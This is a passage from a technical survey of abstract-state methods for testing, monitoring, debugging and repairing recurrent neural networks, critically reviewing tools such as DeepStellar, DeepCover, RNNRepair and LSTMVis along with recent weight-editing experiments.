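People can specify what counts as a valid email address, but not how to turn the sound of English speech into the right words. Since 2018, researchers have therefore used abstract states for two less ambitious purposes: measuring how much of a network's behaviour a set of tests exercises, and flagging inputs the network may get wrong. Both uses assume that errors are more common in states the network rarely reached on the training data.

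### Counting moves on a grid

In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) began with DeepSpeech 0.3.0, an open-source speech recogniser from Mozilla. Its LSTM has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, too many to divide directly into a grid. They ran a fifth of the training recordings through the network, used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the hidden states varied most, and kept the first three. They then divided each direction into equal intervals to form a grid, and counted each cell that contained a hidden state as an abstract state. With ten intervals per direction, the hidden states fell in 553 of the 1,000 cells, and with 100 intervals, in 263,106 of a million.

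DeepCruiser also estimates how likely the network is to move from one state to another on each kind of input. In 2019, Du, Xie and colleagues dropped the inputs in *DeepStellar* and kept a Markov chain, which has only states and the probabilities of moving between them. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the number of recorded moves from $s$ to $s'$ divided by the number of all recorded moves out of $s$. The chain cannot process a recording by itself, but a developer can use it to trace the path that the network took.

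Suppose 100 training recordings produce the following moves among five states. Every recording starts in state 1, and 99 end in state 4 while one ends in state 5.

| Move | Times in training | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 to 2 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 4 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 3 to 4 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 3 to 5 | 1 | 0.10 |

State coverage is the share of the states visited in training that the tests also visit. If $S_M$ is the set of states visited in training and $S_T$ the set visited by the tests, it is

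$$\frac{|S_T \cap S_M|}{|S_M|}$$

State coverage is the share of the automaton's states that the tests visit, and transition coverage is the share of its transitions that they make. In an automaton with five states and six transitions, two test recordings with the state traces 1, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4 visit four states and make four transitions, so state coverage is 80 per cent and transition coverage is 67 per cent. A third recording with the trace 1, 3, 5 adds one state and one transition, which raises state coverage to 100 per cent and transition coverage to 83 per cent.

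A developer can also weight each state by how often training visited it. The first two recordings then cover 99.7 per cent, because state 5 accounts for only one of 330 visits. This version suits checking ordinary behaviour, while someone looking for rare errors would give rare states more weight. Neither version counts cells that training never reached, so Du and colleagues measure those near the visited region separately.

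### Searching for new states

To find errors without a specification, both tools start from inputs that the network handles correctly and alter them in ways that should not change the answer. DeepCruiser has eight alterations for audio, such as adding noise or changing the volume or speed. It limits how many it combines so that a person could still understand the words. If the word error rate (roughly, the share of words that the network gets wrong) exceeds a threshold, DeepCruiser counts the altered recording as an error. If the rate stays within the threshold and the recording reaches a new state, DeepCruiser returns the recording to the pool for further alteration.

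Starting from 100 recordings, this search raised state coverage in 12 hours from 26 to 43 per cent on the coarsest grid and from 5.5 to 28 per cent on the finest. The new recordings had higher word error rates when the search used finer grids. But Du and colleagues did not compare DeepCruiser with random alterations, so the experiment does not show that coverage helped.

The DeepStellar comparison used an LSTM and a GRU that classify handwritten digits. Each search started from the same 100 images and ran for six hours, and the table gives averages over five runs. DeepTest is an earlier tool that treats the network as if it had no memory and tries to activate as many neurons as possible.

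| Search | LSTM: states / transitions covered | LSTM: errors | GRU: states / transitions covered | GRU: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 98% / 53% | 87,596 | 96% / 43% | 69,777 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 98% / 96% | 41,614 | 96% / 94% | 35,228 |
| Random | 86% / 74% | 2,219 | 89% / 72% | 19,738 |
| DeepTest | 65% / 26% | 300 | 69% / 21% | 244 |

State-guided search found 39 times as many errors as random search on the LSTM and 3.5 times as many on the GRU. This is the best evidence that abstract states help find errors in networks without a specification. The same table shows that coverage is a poor measure of success. Random search covered more of the LSTM's transitions than state-guided search but found far fewer errors. The two guided searches reached the same state coverage, yet one found twice as many errors as the other.

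Some of the guided searches' advantage over random search may come from repeated alterations, since they return altered images to the pool and can alter them again. If the random search altered only the originals, its images were easier to classify. The error totals also count distinct images rather than distinct faults. The state-guided search produced an average of 876 errors per starting image on the LSTM, and many of these may have the same cause.

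### Spotting adversarial inputs

An adversarial input has been altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet the network gives a wrong answer. DeepStellar tries to recognise these inputs by comparing the state trace of a new input with the traces of reference inputs that received the same answer. The similarity of two traces is the number of states they share divided by the number of states that appear in either. In the five-state machine, the traces 1, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4 share two of four states, so their similarity is 0.5. They share no moves, so their similarity is 0 when measured by moves instead of states.

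For an image classified as a 7, the references are training images of sevens. For speech, the reference is the network's transcript read aloud by a text-to-speech engine. If an attacker has made the network transcribe a command that nobody spoke, the hidden states for the attacker's recording should differ from those for a clear reading of the command. A simple classifier then learns which similarities are low enough to suggest an attack.

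Du and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best results were 0.97, 0.93 and 0.93 for three kinds of attack on the digit LSTM, and 0.89 for an older version of DeepSpeech. The paper's abstract describes the 0.97 as 97 per cent accuracy, but an AUC does not measure the share of attacks that a detector catches.

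These results are also the best from 26 combinations of grid and similarity measure, and they depended heavily on the choice. Three directions with 80 intervals each gave the 0.97 on digits but 0.5 on speech, where ten intervals worked best. On the finer grid, the speech network had 183,724 states, so two recordings of the same sentence may have had almost no states in common. A developer also needs adversarial examples to find a good grid. The experiments used the same attack methods for training and testing, so they do not show whether the detector would recognise a new kind of attack.

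### A machine with 25 states

A map with thousands of states can support counting, but it is too large for a person to read. In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) argue that a fixed grid also splits natural groups of hidden states. They instead use k-means to cluster the hidden states from every step of the training inputs, and they add a new state whenever a test input falls too far from the outermost clusters. Their networks have 64 recurrent units and classify either handwritten digits or one-second recordings of eight words, such as "stop" and "left".

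Golshanrad and Faghih judge a machine mainly by its purity. For each state, they take the training inputs that end there and count how many received the label the network gives most often there. Purity is the total of these counts divided by the number of inputs. If 100 recordings end in a state, and the network labels 90 of them "go" and 10 "no", the state adds 90 to the total.

Two further measures describe size. Richness is the average number of inputs per final state (a state in which at least one input ends), and scale is the number of final states per class. Their product is always the number of inputs per class, which is 6,000 for the digits, so either one determines the other. An overall score, called goodness, is richness times purity to the tenth power.

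The table compares DeepCover with DeepStellar's grid and with a version of the grid that chooses its directions to separate the network's answers.

| Data | Network | Grid: states (purity) | Improved grid: states (purity) | DeepCover: states (purity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LSTM | 655 (76%) | 496 (90%) | 25 (93%) |
| Digits | Elman | 21 (49%) | 54 (81%) | 100 (94%) |
| Digits | GRU | 7 (19%) | 61 (78%) | 25 (97%) |
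| Words | LSTM | 187,660 (99%) | 521 (89%) | 25 (93%) |
| Words | GRU | 14 (36%) | 1,324 (99%) | 15 (98%) |

DeepCover's machines are usually much smaller for the same purity, but the comparison is not quite fair to the grid. Golshanrad and Faghih say they chose the best settings for each method using their own measures, but a grid with seven states cannot separate ten digits, and its goodness rounds to 0. A grid so fine that every image ended in its own cell would have scored 1.

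High purity is also a weak form of faithfulness. It means that a developer who knows the final state can usually guess the network's answer, which is unsurprising because the output layer computes the answer from the last hidden state. Purity doesn't measure whether the transitions are right, and the machine still needs the network to determine its next state. The digit LSTM was over 95 per cent accurate, while guessing from the final state disagrees with it on 7 per cent of training inputs, so the disagreements could include every input that the network gets wrong.

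### Does coverage reveal faults?

Golshanrad and Faghih also propose six coverage measures that count only the states where inputs end, not all the states they pass through. One counts the states where a test input ended but no training input did. To validate the measures, they generated 1,000 test sets of 1,000 altered inputs each and compared the network's accuracy on whole test sets with its accuracy on the inputs that reached the states in question.

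The difference was statistically significant in all ten combinations of data, network and extraction method, both for the measure just described and for DeepStellar's transition coverage. DeepStellar's state coverage gave a significant difference in all four combinations for words but only one of six for digits. However, the test does not distinguish higher accuracy from lower, and with 1,000 test sets even a small difference can be significant. It also does not show whether a test set with higher coverage contains more errors, which a developer choosing between test sets needs to know.

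In studies of image classifiers without memory, test coverage has generally been a poor indicator of errors. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compares a fine-grained coverage measure with the share of adversarial images in 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The rank correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. Five other measures showed no moderate or strong positive correlation either. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) covers 210 combinations of model, data, coverage measure and test-set size, and concludes that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection". In *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), tests chosen by neuron coverage sometimes found errors at about the same rate as tests chosen at random.

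*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) argues that coverage is useful if a network behaves similarly on all inputs in the same region, because one test can then stand for many. But adversarial inputs turn up throughout the regions that coverage measures define, so a correct answer on one input is weak evidence that the network will handle others in that region correctly.

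The even-*a* network has the same problem, even though its abstract states describe it exactly. The string *babab* visits all three states and makes every transition between them, including those from a state to itself. It has two *a*'s, so the network correctly accepts it, and this one test gives 100 per cent state and transition coverage without revealing an error. If the measure also distinguishes transitions by input symbol, adding *aaaa* completes the coverage, again without an error. The faulty state is also common, since 99 per cent of strings of length ten end there.

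Coverage also rises with inputs that cause few errors. Du and colleagues took 100 speech recordings and added either 1,100 mildly altered recordings or 1,100 adversarial ones, whose transcripts had more errors. On a coarse grid, the mildly altered recordings raised state coverage from 67.9 to 74.5 per cent, and the adversarial ones raised it to 74.1 per cent. On a much finer grid, the adversarial recordings raised coverage more, from 1.7 to 13.9 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent for the mildly altered ones.

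In *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) defend coverage as a way to make tests diverse, so that they find different kinds of fault instead of many versions of one. They write that a coverage measure need not correlate strongly with adversarial inputs. Their measure for LSTMs follows the sum of the hidden values over time, cuts this curve into five segments and rounds each to one of three levels, which gives $3^5 = 243$ patterns for the tests to cover. When they started from inputs of only one class, high coverage was hard to reach even with thousands of generated tests, which suggests that the measure responds to diversity.

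Other coverage measures may not respond in the same way. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reports that many existing measures are insensitive to both functional diversity and a test set's ability to find defects. *RNN-Test* (2019), which tests recurrent networks, counts a hidden unit as covered once it has the largest value in the hidden-state vector, so its coverage has no direct connection to the groups of hidden states that make up an automaton's states.

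Researchers still disagree about what counts as coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that a recent measure called NLC does not qualify, in part because its values have no upper bound. A coverage measure needs a list of requirements that tests can complete. Two of DeepCover's six measures also fail that standard because they can keep growing as test inputs create new states. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether test sets that cover more abstract states of a recurrent network also contain more errors.

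### Predicting errors while the network runs

Golshanrad and Faghih's other use for their machine is a monitor that estimates whether the network's latest answer is wrong. They run inputs with known answers through the network, note its errors, and train a decision tree to predict them from six features of the state trace:

- the share of training inputs ending in the same state that received the same answer
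- the number of such inputs
- the number of transitions never seen in training
- the number of states never seen in training
- the product of the transition probabilities along the trace
- the average of those probabilities

In the five-state machine, the trace 1, 3, 5 has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, while 1, 2, 4 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. If unusual paths lead to errors, the first trace is more likely to produce one.

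The monitor's AUC was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 when the features came from DeepStellar's grid. The share of inputs with the same answer accounted for 78 per cent of the tree's feature importance and their number for 13 per cent. The four features that describe the path or new states accounted for only 9 per cent, including less than 1 per cent for the probability of the whole trace. Importance scores can understate a feature that overlaps with another, but these scores give little support to the idea that errors occur mainly on rare paths, and they suggest that mixed answers within a state are a much stronger sign of error.

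The monitor may not need a state machine. A state with mixed answers probably lies near the boundary between two classes, where the network's output probabilities are also likely to be close together. The network already computes these probabilities, but Golshanrad and Faghih do not compare their monitor with them. The two most important features require the final state and the network's answer, so the monitor can give its full warning only after the network has read the whole input.

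A monitor with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. For example, a monitor with an AUC of 0.9 might catch 80 per cent of errors while also flagging 17 per cent of correct answers. If the network gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong, that monitor gives 40 correct warnings and about 160 false ones.

### From a warning to a diagnosis

Suppose the network labels a recording "go", but the monitor flags it because most training recordings that ended in the same state received the label "no". The decision tree can show the developer this reason, but not which sound caused the error or what was missing from the training data. The network's label may also be right, since an unfamiliar accent can take the network through new states without causing an error.

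A network that has learned a wrong rule may show no warning signs. When the even-*a* network reads *aaa*, it follows familiar transitions to state 2. It accepted every training string that ended in this common state. The monitor's strongest features have the same values for *aaa*, which the network misclassifies, as for *aa*, which it classifies correctly.

A developer can see the fault by sorting the strings that end in state 2 by their correct labels instead of the network's answers. Of the length-ten strings that end there, 511 should be accepted and 502 rejected, so the state combines two groups that the network should distinguish. Detecting this requires correct labels for some of the inputs that reach the state, however common or rare the state is.

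## Tracing an error to training data and repairing it

In *RNNRepair*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2021) use the training data to decide how to repair an error. Their method records which training examples passed through each abstract state and uses this record to choose new training data for a given error. The developer then retrains the network. This tests the locality premise fairly directly, because it shows whether data chosen using abstract states corrects more errors than data chosen at random.

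### Linking states to training examples

The method builds its record in four steps.

1. Run every training example through the network and save the hidden state after each element.
2. Group these vectors with a Gaussian mixture. A group's stability is the share of its vectors that receive the group's most common answer from the network.
3. Start with one group and add more until the average stability reaches a chosen threshold.
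4. For every abstract state $q$ and input element $x$, list the training examples in which the network read $x$ while in $q$. Call this list $I(q, x)$.

The lists separate different uses of the same word. Xie and colleagues give the example of "point", whose meaning differs between a sentence about a sharp pencil and one about pointing at people. If the network is in different states before the two uses, an error on one leads only to training sentences that use the word the same way.

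The result has abstract states but no transition function, so it is not a full automaton and cannot process an input without the network. It only has to group hidden states that the network treats alike, not reproduce the network's answers.

To compare whole inputs, the method describes each step of an input by its abstract state, the share of training vectors in that state with each answer, and the network's current answer. A training example counts as influential for a test input if their descriptions are similar. In one example, an LSTM reads an image of an 8 one row of pixels at a time. After nine rows its answer is 7. At later steps the answer is 3, 2, 3, 0 and 9, and after the last row it is 8. In the final abstract state, 98 per cent of the training vectors have the answer 8, while in the state after nine rows the most common answer accounts for only 35 per cent.

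To check how much information these descriptions keep, Xie and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on them. It classified 97.5 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.5 per cent for the LSTM. In recognising toxic online comments, it scored 89.0 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent for the original GRU. These accuracy figures do not measure whether the classifier makes the same mistakes as the network.

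The answer shares alone gave 97.3 per cent on digits, while the state numbers alone gave 80.0 per cent. This is probably because an arbitrary number is harder for a classifier to use than a list of shares. Xie and colleagues conclude instead that the shares capture more information, but a state's number determines its shares, so the shares can't contain more information than the number.

### An unfamiliar word

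When part of an input causes an error, the method looks for elements that the network rarely read in the same state during training. An element is suspect if $I(q, x)$ contains fewer examples than a threshold, which was five in the experiments. The paper's example is a positive sentence that the network classifies as negative.

| Word | Network's answer after the word | Training examples with this word in the same state |
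|---|---|---|
| Just | positive | 43 |
| noticed | positive | 11 |
| who | positive | 19 |
| gave | positive | 5 |
| that | positive | 89 |
| lulz | negative | 0 |

Only "lulz" falls below the threshold. A threshold of six would also flag "gave", which did no harm. A low count can therefore suggest the cause of an error but can't confirm it. It is still easier to use here than in a monitor, because the developer already knows that the network got the sentence wrong and only has to choose among its words.

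The repair inserts the suspect word into training sentences at the point where the network is in the same state, $q$. These sentences must have the label that the misclassified sentence should have had, and the method assumes that the extra word does not change that label. They presumably come from all training sentences that pass through $q$. The paper's formula takes them from $I(q, x)$, which cannot be right, because that list has fewer than five members and is empty for "lulz".

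Xie and colleagues tested this on toxic comments and film reviews. In the baseline, they inserted the same suspect words into randomly chosen sentences. The table gives the share of errors that disappeared after retraining.

| Sentences changed | Toxic comments: random | Toxic comments: same state | Film reviews: random | Film reviews: same state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.6% | 50.0% | 26.1% | 30.4% |
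| 15 | 63.2% | 65.6% | 21.7% | 52.2% |
| 25 | 65.9% | 72.7% | 47.8% | 60.9% |
| 35 | 66.4% | 81.8% | 47.8% | 65.2% |
| 45 | 61.4% | 81.8% | 60.9% | 65.2% |

Choosing sentences by state worked better than choosing them at random in every row, but 45 random sentences still corrected about 61 per cent of the errors on both tasks. Knowing which word to add seems to matter more than knowing the state in which to add it. Xie and colleagues do not report how many of these errors would have disappeared if they had retrained the network on its original data alone.

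The samples are also small. Xie and colleagues selected 23 errors on toxic comments and 115 on film reviews, and say they repeated the experiments with ten random seeds. But all ten film-review rates are multiples of 1/23, which would be very unlikely if they were averages over ten runs on 115 errors. If the rates come from 23 errors, the difference at 45 sentences is one error, 15 against 14.

The experiment covers only positive inputs that the network classified as negative, such as a harmless comment flagged because of the word "heck". Xie and colleagues left out the opposite errors, including toxic comments that the network let through, because no single word seemed to cause them. In content moderation, developers may most want to repair those errors.

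Finding "lulz" may not require abstract states either. A developer could look for the word at which the network's answer turns from positive to negative, which in the example is also "lulz". Xie and colleagues do not compare their rule with this method.

### New images close to an error

Other errors come from the input as a whole. For a misclassified image, Xie and colleagues rank the training images by influence and find that most of the top ones belong to the class the network wrongly chose. To repair the error, they take the influential images from the correct class, rotate or shift them, and keep a new image only if it is more similar to the misclassified one than any of the influential images from the wrong class. They then add the images they kept to the training set.

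To find errors that were not due to chance, Xie and colleagues trained seven LSTMs on handwritten digits and selected the 23 test images that all seven misclassified. They then generated seven new images for each of these errors, 161 in total. Finally, they trained 50 networks on the original data, 50 on the original data plus the new images, and 50 on the original data plus 161 randomly chosen images from the same process.

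| Training data | Average number of errors corrected | Errors that no network corrected | Errors that over half the networks corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 of 23 (5.7%) | 8 | 0 |
| With random new images | 4.3 of 23 (18.7%) | 4 | 4 |
| With images chosen by influence | 11.7 of 23 (50.9%) | 0 | 13 |

This is the paper's strongest result. The first row rules out luck in retraining as the explanation, and the second shows that extra images are not enough. But the comparison covers only 23 images, which Xie and colleagues used both to choose the new data and to score the repair. It therefore doesn't show whether the networks also improved on other digits of the same kind, as they should if the repair had corrected a wrong rule.

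### Sevens labelled as ones

An error may also come from wrong labels in the training data. Xie and colleagues took the 1s and 7s from the digit data, changed the labels of 30 per cent of the training 7s to 1, and trained a network to tell the two digits apart. They then ranked the training images by their influence on the network's test errors and counted how many wrong labels a developer would find by checking the images in that order.

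RNNRepair compares its ranking with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how a prediction would change if a given example were removed from the training data. Koh and Liang introduced this approach to neural networks in 2017, and Hara and colleagues published a variant in 2019 that follows the steps of training. RNNRepair instead measures the similarity of state traces, and two inputs may have similar traces even if removing one from the training data would not affect the network's answer on the other.

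Hara's variant found wrong labels fastest. But the network still classified many of the mislabelled images as 7, so Xie and colleagues argue that these images had little to do with its errors. When they counted only mislabelled images that the network classified as 1, their own ranking and Koh and Liang's did better. This count favours RNNRepair because its similarity measure includes the network's answers. The number of test errors corrected after fixing the labels is a fairer measure, and Xie and colleagues report that their ranking also did well on it.

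Once RNNRepair had built its abstract states, it ranked the training images in 1.16 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds for Koh and Liang's method and 5,691 seconds for Hara's. Building the states took another 76 seconds, so RNNRepair was slightly slower than Koh and Liang's method for a single analysis. It is faster only when a developer repeats the analysis on the same network.

### Tracing the third *a*

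The counting rule can find the fault in the even-*a* network if no training string had more than two *a*'s and the clustering separates all three states. In that case, no training string has an *a* at state 2, so the rule correctly flags the third *a* of *aaa*.

The repair still fails. The correct label for *aaa* is "reject", so the method needs training strings that pass through state 2 and have that label. None exist, because every training string that reaches state 2 has exactly two *a*'s and belongs in the language. Dropping the condition on labels would make the result worse, because inserting an *a* into *aab* and keeping the label "accept" would reinforce the network's existing error. A developer can use the location of the fault, but has to label the new strings from the specification.

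The clustering may also stop too early. If it divides the hidden states into an accepting and a rejecting group, both have a stability of 100 per cent, so the method adds no third group. States 0 and 2 then share a group, as they did under k-means with two clusters. Many training strings have an *a* at state 0, so the rule no longer flags the third *a*.

If the training data contained many strings with three or more *a*'s but the network still learned the wrong rule, the count at state 2 is high even with perfect clusters. RNNRepair seems best suited to gaps in the data that a developer can fill without changing any labels, such as unfamiliar words.

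### Transitions that errors have in common

Another approach uses the network's errors instead of gaps in its training data. Testers of ordinary software rank lines of code by how often failing tests run them compared with passing tests. *PAFL* (Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a probabilistic automaton extracted from the network. It scores each sequence of $n$ transitions by how suspicious it is, then averages the scores along an input's path.

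A simple version scores each transition by the share of strings using it that the network gets wrong. Among the fifteen shortest strings for the even-*a* network, only *aaa* uses the faulty transition from state 2 back to itself on *a*, and the network gets it wrong, so that transition scores 100 per cent. The next highest score is 20 per cent, for the transition from state 1 to state 2. Among strings of length ten, 968 use the faulty transition and the network gets 502 of them wrong, a score of 52 per cent. The harmless loop at state 2 on *b* scores 50 per cent, close enough that a small sample could reverse the order.

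Short errors are therefore more useful than long ones for finding a faulty transition, which is another reason to prefer a search that returns short errors. Longer sequences of transitions may help when an error depends on the context. In tests on eight datasets with simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, the scores identified faulty parts when $n$ was greater than one. Ishimoto and colleagues report that PAFL picked out the inputs related to an error better than the existing method did in 66.74 per cent of settings. This comparison tested localisation, and a developer would still have to find a repair.

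### What retraining breaks

In their main text, Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy on other inputs after retraining, so their success rates do not show whether the repairs caused errors on inputs the network previously got right.

In *AIREPAIR*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2022) independently tested RNNRepair on three networks that classify handwritten digits, using a platform they built to run different repair tools on the same networks. They also tested DeepState, which uses changes in a recurrent network's state to select inputs that the network has probably misclassified. These inputs can be added to the training data once they have correct labels. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

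| Network | Accuracy before repair | Change after RNNRepair | Change after DeepState |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.60% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 98.54% | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| GRU | 98.93% | −0.33 | +0.18 |

Accuracy fell on all three networks after repair with RNNRepair. The standard test set has 10,000 images, so the GRU made about 33 more errors than the roughly 107 it made before. The other two networks made nine and six more errors, which could easily be chance. Song and colleagues repeated each experiment three times but don't report how much the results varied.

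A change in accuracy also hides how many answers changed. If a repair corrects $r$ errors and breaks $b$ correct answers among $N$ test inputs, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{r - b}{N}$$

A net loss of nine correctly classified images could mean that nine answers became wrong and none were corrected, or that 21 became wrong and 12 were corrected. Song and colleagues report only the total, so we can't tell which happened.

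The comparison also does not show that DeepState is the better repair tool. Overall accuracy is a natural measure for DeepState, which aims to improve the network in general, but RNNRepair targets particular errors, and Song and colleagues do not report how many of those each tool corrected. A developer who needs a particular mistake fixed may accept a small loss of accuracy elsewhere, but can decide only after measuring both the targeted errors corrected and the accuracy lost.

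### Changing the weights directly

Retraining requires data that a developer may not have, since the network may come from a third party or its training data may be private (*PRUNE*, 2025). Two other kinds of repair avoid retraining. One changes selected weights, and the other adds a small patch network that corrects the answers on certain inputs.

According to *NeuRecover* (2022), *Arachne* (2019) changes weights in two steps. It first searches the weights connected to the final layer for those that most affect the error. It then adjusts them by particle swarm optimisation, a search in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. NeuRecover uses the history of training to limit regressions. Kim and colleagues say it picks weights that changed a lot during training, do not help with what the network has learned, and harm its results on inputs it used to classify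 correctly.

Methods like Arachne's run into a difficulty with recurrent networks. Suppose that *aa* and *aaa* leave the even-*a* network in almost the same hidden state. The final layer receives only that state, so few changes to its weights could make the network accept one string and reject the other. The repair has to change $g$ instead, which may also change the network's output on other strings.

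The same difficulty arises with repairs that come with guarantees. *WARP* (2026) edits one layer of a transformer, a type of network that does not carry a hidden state from word to word. It approximates the effect of an edit as linear and solves for new weights under constraints that correct the chosen errors and preserve other answers. The inputs to the edited layer stay fixed during the repair. A recurrent layer takes its own earlier output as part of its input at each step, so editing the layer also changes its inputs. Even in transformers, the constraints can become impossible to satisfy together as the number of errors grows.

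No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used abstract states to repair a recurrent network, although methods for selecting retraining data for these networks continued to appear in 2025. In the closest recent experiment, reported in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) asked a language model to edit the weights of Elman networks. These networks have 1,218 weights and play a repeated game with two possible moves. Each implements a finite automaton, so the answers can be checked exactly.

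A mid-sized DeepSeek model was given the weights of a working network, and in 62 of 66 attempts it recovered an automaton that matched the network on every sequence of up to ten moves. In a separate task, two output weights had been changed, which made the network choose the wrong move in one state. The model found the shortest sequence leading to a wrong move in 5 of 18 attempts and repaired the network in 4 of 18. It did both in only two attempts. It typically changed one weight, although exactly undoing the damage required changing two.

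Reading the automaton from the weights was thus much easier than repairing them, even though the fault affected a single state and lay in the output layer, where it did not disturb any transitions. Crayton tested one model on six faulty networks, so the repair rate is uncertain and may not hold for stronger models. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) planted two or three faults in each of 42 pretrained networks of various kinds and gave AI agents 25 minutes to repair each network. Most agents recovered between 10 and 38 per cent of the lost performance, but GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80 per cent. The agents usually located the faults, but they often failed because they undid a correct edit when it did not raise the score at once, as happens when another fault is still in place.

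Planted faults are easier to repair in one respect than wrong rules learned in training, because the network had correct weights before the damage. Faro and colleagues accepted only faults that an agent could reverse exactly. By contrast, a network that never learned to count past two *a*'s has no earlier correct version to restore.

The success of a repair also depends heavily on the type of evidence available. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra on *WEBench*, a benchmark of 210 tasks on small networks. The model passed all 59 repair tests in which the weights alone determined the right answer, but 25 of the 79 in which success depended on real data it could not see. All the failures involved photo classifiers that had been further trained on wrong labels. In the task family with the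 most failures, the model chose the size of every repair by judgement and never ran the repaired network.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) includes the kind of regression check that the RNNRepair experiments lack, although it is not specifically about recurrent networks. A language model edited the networks and removed all 16 flaws it had detected. In a search of about 20 million further inputs per repair, 12 of the repairs broke no correct decisions and two broke one each. Retraining the networks on their own schedule took about three seconds and repaired all 18 every time. Retraining only the units that the language model had edited failed on the networks in the pilot study, so units that one method can use to repair a network may not work for another method.

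## Interactive tools that show developers a network's states

RNNRepair can flag the third *a* of *aaa*, but a person still has to work out what the network should have done there and label the new training strings. Several research groups have built tools that help by displaying the network's states. The judgement premise is that people can tell from such a display what is wrong. A 2023 user study tested this premise with a state machine.

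### Coloured characters, curves and word clouds

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They coloured each character of the text by the value of one memory cell at a time, from red for −1 to blue for +1. Some cells had a clear role. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the next line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement. The cell for quotation marks kept working over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100.

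A developer can use this display to see where a network loses track of an open quotation. Suppose one value in the even-*a* network is blue whenever the network accepts and red whenever it rejects. If the four characters of *aaaa* are coloured red, blue, blue and blue, the display reveals a fault at the third *a*, which should be red, even though the final answer is right.

Most values are much harder to interpret. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) rarely found a single value with a clear meaning in networks for text and DNA, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They had more success with a network that predicts the chords of pop songs, which follow regular progressions.

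LSTMVis looks for groups of hidden units that are active together. It plots each unit's value as a curve along the text. The user selects a few words and a threshold, and the tool finds the units whose values stay above the threshold throughout the selection. It then searches a large body of text for passages in which many of the same units are active and lists the 50 best matches. If the matches have something in common, the user has a hypothesis about what these units store.

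Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM trained on parentheses nested up to four deep, with digits that give the current depth. Selecting "(4" returned passages at depth four. In a network trained on newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost only noun phrases. They point out that the tool cannot confirm a hypothesis, such as that the network's states distinguish noun phrases, so they tested this one separately on a whole set of labelled phrases. The patterns of active units separated noun phrases from verb phrases.

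A set of active units works much like an abstract state, except that the user defines it by choosing a passage, and so needs some idea of where to look. Strobelt and colleagues also tried overviews of all the hidden states, but found few interpretable patterns in large datasets.

The LSTMVis paper's evidence on debugging comes from one researcher, who used the tool on a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. The researcher noticed that one layer used very few of its units and that a badly aligned convolutional layer (one that applies the same small filter along the sequence) had left artefacts in another layer. These observations informed later experiments. An extracted automaton would probably have hidden both problems, because it does not show individual units.

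Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, link hidden units to words. Their tool, RNNVis, estimates how much each unit changes on average when the network reads a word $w$:

$$s(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_t - h_{t-1} \mid x_t = w\right]$$

RNNVis groups units that respond to similar words, and words that affect similar units. It shows the groups of units as "memory chips" next to word clouds. RNNVis groups the numbers within the hidden-state vector, whereas an extraction method groups whole vectors from different moments. Its groups are therefore not abstract states, and it has no transitions to display.

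Ming and colleagues used the tool to diagnose a GRU that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The word clouds lacked strong negative words such as "bad" and "worst", although the data contained them. One expert, also a co-author, suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well. The team then found about three positive reviews for every negative one in the data, an imbalance that a developer could also have found by counting the labels. After they balanced the data by repeating negative reviews and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 per cent. They do not say whether they also balanced the test set. If they did, the two scores are not comparable.

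Four other experts then explored both networks with RNNVis, and all of them correctly guessed which was more accurate. Random guessing would produce that result one time in 16. One expert at first mistook the memory chips for layers of the network.

### DeepSeer's state diagram

DeepSeer shows a network as a state machine. Zhang (2022), one of its developers, argued in a talk that programmers already know how to step through a state machine and inspect each state, so converting a network into one lets them debug it with familiar methods.

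To build the machine, Wang and colleagues run the training texts through the network and record the hidden state after every word or part of a word. They reduce each state from 256 numbers to 20 by principal component analysis, then group the results into 40 clusters with a Gaussian mixture. Each cluster becomes a circle in a diagram. The circle's size shows how often the network entered that state on the training texts, and its colour shows which answer the network tends to give there. The thickness of an arrow shows how often the network moved between two states.

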